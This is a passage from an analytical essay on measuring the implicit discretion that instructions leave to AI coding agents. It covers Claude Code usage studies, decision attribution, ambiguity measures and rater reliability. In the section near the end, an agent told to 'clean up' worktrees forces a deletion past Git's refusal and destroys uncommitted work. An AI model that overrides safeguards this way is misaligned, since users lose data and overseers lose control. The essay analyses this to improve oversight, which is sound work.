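Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent works out a plan with the user before acting, may affect the results. Researchers can't judge from a count alone whether the questions were useful, because they would also need to know how much each answer was worth to the user.

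### How closely people supervise

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and interrupting it.

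Turning on automatic approval gives an agent more practical latitude even when the instruction stays the same. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists the product at autonomy levels 1 to 4. In plan mode it resembles a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval it can take several steps, using different tools, before anyone approves them. Someone who types "clean up the old branches" with automatic approval on may not see which branches the agent deleted until afterwards.

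The length of a turn is a poorer guide to latitude, because a faster model would make the same choices in less time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic nevertheless thinks that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out, that figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Users would also still have reason to check work that has a 50% chance of failing.

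Claude rated the autonomy of 998,481 individual tool calls from the API on a scale of 1 to 10. A low score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Automated checks of a system's health averaged 8.0 and automatic meeting reminders 7.6, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user averaged 3.2. But a health check may leave an agent almost nothing to decide if someone has specified exactly what to check and when. The scale therefore appears to mix freedom from supervision with freedom of choice, so doubling the Economic Index's ratings wouldn't make them comparable with these scores.

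The study found some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80% of tool calls and some human involvement in 73%. Both figures are probably overestimates, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), although complex tasks presumably leave more choices open. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

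Anthropic could not link separate API calls into complete sessions, so it could not see how one choice led to another. It also could not tell whether an apparent financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a customer's staff reviewed the result later. These gaps could make agents look more or less independent than they are.

### Who decides what to do and how to do it

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to counting open choices. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution covers choices such as which files to change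 and which commands to run.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude did more between prompts when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The boundary between planning and execution can be unclear. An agent that deletes old branches instead of archiving them has chosen both an approach, which is planning, and a command, which is execution. Each decision also counts equally, so naming a temporary file has the same weight as removing a colleague's work. A user who makes 80% of the planning decisions could still have left the most important one to the agent.

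The study's results on expertise show why the amount of work an agent does per prompt doesn't measure how vague the prompt is. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, partly by how precisely they framed their directions. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation and several other factors, each step up the five-level expertise scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. So agents worked longer on their own for users who were probably more precise. For example, an accountant who states every rule that a script must enforce can let an agent run for a long time while leaving it few important choices.

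### Did the user mean to hand over the choice?

None of these measures separates explicit from implicit discretion. A model that attributes decisions would label archiving the branches as the agent's decision whether the programmer wrote "archive or delete them, whichever you prefer" or just "clean up the old branches". A rater could distinguish the two requests by their wording, but couldn't tell from the second whether its author left the choice open on purpose.

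Researchers could make part of this distinction with the logs they already have. For each decision attributed to the agent, a rater could record whether the user expressly delegated it, the context settled it, or neither. To learn what users intended, researchers would have to ask them. For the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. In a similar survey, researchers could describe a choice the agent made and ask whether the user had meant to leave it open, much as political scientists have asked agency leaders how much discretion they believe they have. Users would have to answer before learning whether the choice turned out well.

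*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) studies intended latitude by asking software developers where they would stop AI. Three models from different companies classified 1,535 written answers about particular tasks on a five-level scale, according to the most autonomy the developer would tolerate for that task. Using several companies' models reduces the influence of any one of them.

People's stated limits may not match their behaviour. A developer who objects to automatic deletion in a survey may still switch on automatic approval to save time. Comparing a person's stated limits with their logs could reveal latitude they probably never meant to give, such as when an agent deletes branches after a vague request from a developer who would let it suggest deletions but not perform them.

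In its February study, Anthropic cites two other outside sources. A survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025) found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised by people, and Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by agents. Both findings are broadly compatible with Anthropic's, but neither source provides a second estimate of the 3.4 average or of how people and agents divide decisions.

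### Claude as the judge of Claude

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how autonomous and well supervised its products appear, and its own model produces most of these ratings. However, the company does publish weaknesses in its methods, including the tendency to overestimate human involvement. The rater may also share the agent's defaults. If Claude Code nearly always picks the same payment company, a Claude model rating the session may classify that choice as routine and omit it from the list of decisions.

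Such omissions would overstate how much users decide. Suppose a model lists ten planning decisions in a session and attributes seven to the user, which matches the average share of 70%. If the agent also made four planning decisions that the model missed, the user's true share is 7 out of 14, or 50%. Analysing more sessions would not correct this, because the same kinds of choices would be missing from all of them.

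Privacy rules make the problem harder to detect because researchers mostly cannot read the conversations. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic compared some of the model's classifications with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is a good check on the kind of work done, but a record of a changed file does not show who decided to change it. The classifications also matched a stronger model's in most sessions, though two models can miss the same choice. Anthropic warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

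Independent researchers could avoid some of these limits by recruiting volunteers to share their sessions. People and models from several companies could use the original request and its context to list the choices left open, before seeing what the agent did. They would then be less likely to overlook a choice just because the agent made it without comment.

### What the ratings would miss in a real deletion

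Mergify described an ordinary-looking session in which an agent told to "clean up" unused worktrees forced their removal and lost uncommitted work. The wording contributed, since "remove only worktrees with no uncommitted changes" would have ruled out what the agent did. But the same vague request would have been much safer if the agent had been unable to override Git's refusal. A harness that required specific approval for forced deletions would have given the user a chance to stop it, and a separate copy of the uncommitted work would have made the mistake easy to repair. Any one of these measures could have prevented or limited the loss, so it makes no sense to assign a percentage of the blame to the wording.

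The agent also showed poor judgment. If it tried an ordinary deletion first, Git's refusal showed that the folder contained unsaved work. If it forced the deletion from the start, it bypassed a check meant to protect such work. In either case, the information it needed was in the repository, so a careful agent could have filled the gap in the request without asking anyone.

A session like this would look normal on most of the usage measures. The user decided what to do and the agent decided how, as is typical in Claude Code. If the agent didn't stop to ask, the session would not be counted in the data on why agents stop, and if it finished quickly, the user would have had little chance to interrupt. Someone rating actions for irreversibility might flag the deletion, if they recognised what the force option does. An operator looking for similar cases could search the logs for forced or irreversible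 commands, then check whether the request or its context had authorised each one.

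## Can the measures be combined into one index of implicit discretion?

No published index appears to score how much discretion an instruction leaves to an AI agent, although several scores come close. The Agency-Risk Index in *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, rates an agent from 0 to 3 on criteria such as planning and goal management. The agent's rating would be the same whether its user typed "clean up the old branches" or "archive the branch login-test on my machine". *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) rates from 1 to 5 how independently an agent finished a task. An agent loses no marks for asking about essential missing information, so it can get full marks on a vague request as well as a precise one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegated tasks on many axes that could supply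 parts of an index, including how critical, reversible and subjective a task is.

The closest match to such an index is DELTA, a method from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that scores how ambiguous a policy is. Raters read the policy and a set of cases, and answer separately whether the policy permits each case and whether it prohibits it. "Permits" alone counts as 1, "prohibits" alone as 0, and any other pair of answers as 0.5. If *x* is the raters' average for a case, the case's ambiguity is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The policy's score is the average ambiguity of all the cases.

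If ten people all answer that "clean up the old branches" neither permits nor prohibits an agent from emailing every branch's author, DELTA gives the instruction its maximum score of 1, even though they all agree. That suits a measure of implicit discretion, which often comes from what an instruction leaves unsaid. But like the entropy of readers' verdicts, DELTA measures doubt about what a text permits rather than how much it permits.

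### Six measures on one instruction

The table applies each kind of measure to "clean up the old branches in our code repository".

| Measure | What it counts | What researchers must know beforehand | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | People who say the agent may take a given action, such as deleting a branch idle for ten weeks | The agent's context, and which actions to ask about | The permitted set |
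| Spread of results | Groups of matching outcomes over repeated runs | Which differences between outcomes matter | The agent's choice |
| Disagreement between readers | How evenly readers split on whether each outcome complies | A list of outcomes, and who the readers should be | Doubt about the edge of the permitted set |
| Removal test | The fall in success when "the branch login-test" becomes "the old one" | The complete instruction and the intended result | The agent's choice, compared with one intention |
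| Value of information | The expected gain from asking, say, "delete or archive?" | The chance of each reading and the value of each outcome | The stakes |
| Usage rating | A model's score for how much the user let the agent decide | The session log and a rating scale | The agent's choice, mixed with explicit permission |

None of the six measures covers the permitted set, the agent's choice and the stakes together. They also need different information. A company could compute a usage rating for every session in its logs, but a removal test requires knowing what the programmer really intended, and the value of information requires knowing how bad each mistake would be. An index that used all six would therefore work only on test instructions for which researchers had collected this information in advance.

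### Do the measures agree with each other?

No published study appears to have applied several of these measures to the same agent instructions and reported how closely they agree. The closest evidence comes from policies and from questions to chatbots, and it is discouraging for a combined index.

DELTA used 20 university speech policies written for the study, paired with 20 real campus controversies. Thirty US adults, balanced by political party, judged each policy. DELTA then scored the same policies in four automated ways and compared each resulting ranking with the human one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Raters simulated by a language model reached 0.48. Scores from a dictionary of how concrete each word is had almost no relationship with the human results. Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity did slightly better than the dictionary,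 and asking it to imagine how much people would disagree also worked poorly.

The two direct ratings ranked a second set of policies in nearly the reverse order of DELTA. The researchers had built this set to mislead the direct ratings, using vague-sounding policies that lead to agreement and concrete-sounding ones that lead to disputes. The result therefore shows that the measures can contradict each other, but not that they usually do.

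Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) tested several measures on questions that people had labelled ambiguous or clear, in *From Answers to Interpretations*. One was Hou and colleagues' method, which compares a model's answers under different clarifications. Nahum and colleagues' own method groups the clarifications into distinct readings and takes the entropy of those readings, without collecting any answers. The table shows how often an ambiguous question scored higher than a clear one with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where chance is 50%.

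| Measure | General questions (AmbigQA) | Requests to a database (AMBROSIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 66.7% | 58.2% |
| Spread of answers under clarifications | 72.0% | 56.5% |
| Spread of readings | 71.5% | 61.5% |

The answer-based method did best on general questions and worst on database requests. Nahum and colleagues suggest this is because one reading of a database request can produce many correct queries that are written differently. Agents' tasks are similar, since an agent can usually reach the same result by several routes. Ambiguity can also go undetected when different readings lead to the same answer. For example, the height in "What is the tallest building in the world?" could be measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip, but both readings may give the same building.

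A similar problem affects code. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that models often settled on a single reading of a large fraction of underspecified programming tasks. For those tasks, the spread of results would presumably be small even though a human would rate the instructions as underspecified, so the spread would understate the model's discretion.

### Deciding what the index measures

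Measures of implicit discretion disagree partly because they rest on different definitions of it. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science that separates a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. The broad concept might be an agent's leeway. An explicit definition might be "the number of materially different courses of action that an instruction permits in a given situation, leaving out choices the principal expressly handed over". The instrument could be a panel of readers with a fixed set of questions. Separating these lets programmers, managers and the colleagues whose work is at risk argue about the definition without understanding the statistics.

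AI researchers often skip or rush this step. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend measuring the components of a composite concept separately, but accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

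Psychologists check validity partly by measuring several traits with several methods. Two methods should agree about the same trait, and this agreement should be stronger than any correlation between different traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied this check to personality scores for simulated users. The methods agreed about the same trait in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests also showed that this agreement was stronger than the correlations with other traits.

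An index of discretion would need the same check. Suppose people and AI models each estimate how many actions an instruction permits and rate the stakes. If the models' counts of permitted actions correlate more strongly with their own ratings of the stakes than with people's counts, the models' counts probably reflect an overall impression of danger.

Combining the measures statistically would not avoid this problem. Researchers can use factor analysis to look for a common cause behind many scores, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in language models' test results seemed to be mostly a proxy for model size. Similarly, a common factor behind measures of discretion might be task difficulty, which affects both the spread of results and the success rate.

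### Getting the same score twice

An index also has to be reliable, giving similar scores when researchers repeat the measurement. In *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), four people compared 50 pairs of prompts and judged which prompt in each pair was more specific, or whether both were equally specific. Two raters gave the same answer 45.3% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Many pairs combined prompts for unrelated tasks, so people might agree more when comparing two versions of the same instruction.

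Using an AI model as the rater makes it cheap to collect thousands of judgments, but more judgments from one model help only up to a point. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out the limit for tests that an AI judge scores. For an index of instructions, let *V* be the real variation between instructions and *B* the variation that arises because raters find different instructions clear. With *n* raters and an unlimited number of test situations, reliability can't rise above

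*V* ÷ (*V* + *B*/*n*).

If *V* is 3 and *B* is 1, the limit is 0.75 with one rater, 0.86 with two and 0.90 with three. More repositories would not correct a rater that always rates coding instructions as clearer than other raters do. Only additional raters help, and they help less if they share the same errors. Anand found that a single current judge could not reach the conventional standard of 0.8 on MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, however many questions it scored.

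Asking judges to compare two responses instead of scoring each one raised this limit to 0.986. But a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, so raters of instructions should see each pair in both orders. Comparison also doesn't make up for an unclear question, as the low agreement in *PROMPT2BOX* shows.

A rater can give stable scores and still miss changes in meaning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to texts and measured how seven AI judges reacted. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. Researchers could test raters of instructions in the same way. Adding "please" to the branch instruction should not change its score, while replacing "archive" with "clean up" should raise it.

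### Fixing the situations, the differences and the stakes

An instruction has no single permitted set, because what it permits depends on where the agent carries it out. The branch instruction left up to 32 courses of action open (5 bits), but only 8 (3 bits) in a repository where every cut-off for "old" selected the same branches. If nine in ten test repositories are of the second kind, the average is 3.2 bits, and if only one in ten is, the average is 4.8 bits. Two companies could therefore get different results for the same instruction because they tested it in a different mix of repositories.

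An index therefore needs a fixed set of situations that resemble those in which people use the instruction. Reusing available repositories would be easier, and Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of the tests they reviewed relied at least partly on convenience samples. The set need not be very large. In the study of campus policies, random samples of 10 cases and 10 simulated raters gave rankings that correlated at 0.87 with those from all 20 cases and 30 raters. That shows how stable the rankings were within one collection, but a different collection might produce different rankings.

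Before they see any results, researchers must also decide which differences between outcomes are material, because the grouping rule can change the entropy so much. One possible rule treats two outcomes as different if they leave different work recoverable or affect different people. The exact label on an archived branch would then not count, though it should for a team whose software finds archived branches by their labels. A single rule for every kind of work seems unrealistic, so each score would have to be reported with its grouping rule.

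The weights for stakes should apply to the choice left open, not to the task as a whole. "Delete the customer database named test-4" is a drastic instruction, but it leaves the agent little to decide. "Delete the test database" is dangerous if two databases fit the description and one holds real records. Reversibility, one of the axes in Tomašev and colleagues, could serve as a rough weight when nobody knows how much harm a mistake would do. The weights also depend on whose losses are counted.

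### When the model changes but the words don't

Two models can affect an index: the agent that carries out the instruction and the model that rates it. A new agent may behave differently, so the part of the index that records the agent's choice should be able to change. The permitted set depends on the words and their context, so the part that measures it should stay the same when either model changes. Measures based on a model's answers don't separate these two parts. When Nahum and colleagues kept the questions and clarifications fixed and switched to a smaller answering model, the ability to detect ambiguity fell by as much as 4.2 percentage points.

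A new rater can shift every score even when the instructions and the agent stay the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays. All five model version changes that the study examined shifted the marks for the same essays, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model also became unavailable during the study, so an organisation can't count on keeping the same rater.

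Sunkavalli recommends three fairly simple remedies: using a fixed version of the rater, regularly re-marking a set of "anchor" essays, and adjusting the scale before combining marks from different versions. Re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. Calibrating the marks against human ones reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1, although the models still disagreed about individual essays.

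For an index of discretion, the anchors would be instructions that people had already scored. Researchers should also keep records of the agents' runs so that more than one rater can score them. Suppose the old rater scores the spread of the old agent's runs at 40, and the new rater scores the new agent's runs at 46. If the old rater scores the new agent's runs at 41, the new agent accounts for 1 point of the rise and the new rater for the other 5. Without that third score, a company might conclude its new agent was much less predictable.

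New tools can also give an agent more ways to act on the same instruction, so whoever builds the index would have to state whether it covers everything the instruction permits or only what that agent can carry out.

### One number or several?

A single number would allow comparisons that are hard to make from separate tables of entropy, disagreement and expected losses. A company could check whether its standing instructions had become looser over a year, and an insurer could compare two companies that use agents for similar work.

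Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built such a scale for the capabilities of AI models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, giving each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*. A model's expected score on a test depends on *C* − *D* and on how quickly scores rise with capability on that test. Because different tests have some models in common, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. Companies that scored their instructions in different situations could link their scores in a similar way if they had some anchor instructions in common.

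Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. A single number still works fairly well because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. There is no comparable evidence that an instruction with a large permitted set also tends to produce varied behaviour or have high stakes.

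The available results support a profile, which reports several scores side by side, more than a single index. In AM-Bench, when constraints were ambiguous, DeepSeek-v4 Flash completed 5.0 percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.3, but its success rate, which also required following the rules, was 12.7 points lower. Huang and colleagues found that, across all the incomplete instructions, the Codex harness was more likely than NullClaw to succeed at least once in three runs but less likely to succeed in all three. These results rank agents and harnesses rather than instructions, but a combined score for instructions could hide similar reversals.

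Better measurement may not remove such conflicts. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared measures of diversity and novelty in AI creative writing. Each measure was almost perfectly reliable, but they agreed only moderately, so random error could not explain the disagreement. The paper recommends reporting the different families of measures together.

The next table shows how much a single index of discretion would depend on its weights. The first instruction allows four cut-offs for "old" and leaves open whether to include merged branches and whether to show a list first, which makes 16 courses of action. Two branches fit the second instruction. The permitted set and the agent's spread each score 20 points per bit. The figures for spread and stakes are invented.

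| | "Archive the old branches on my machine" | "Delete the release branch we no longer need from the team's remote" |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted set | 80 (4 bits) | 20 (1 bit) |
| Agent's spread | 60 (3 bits) | 10 (0.5 bits) |
| Stakes of the open choices | 10 | 90 |
| Index with equal weights | 50 | 40 |
| Index with half the weight on stakes | 40 | 52.5 |

The first instruction appears to leave more discretion when all the measures have equal weight, but the second does when stakes get half the weight and the other measures split the rest evenly. The order changes when stakes get about 41% of the weight, and nothing in the instructions determines whether the right weight is 30% or 50%.

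A single index can also stay the same while its components change. Suppose a new version of the agent settles on one way of archiving branches, so the first instruction's spread score falls from 60 to 10. Meanwhile, the team starts keeping the only copy of some work on the programmer's machine, so the stakes score rises from 10 to 60. With equal weights, the index is still 50, even though a consistent mistake could now destroy irreplaceable work.

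An organisation that publishes a single index should therefore also publish the component scores and the weights. An insurer could then put more weight on the stakes, while a team that mainly wants predictable agents could put more on the spread.
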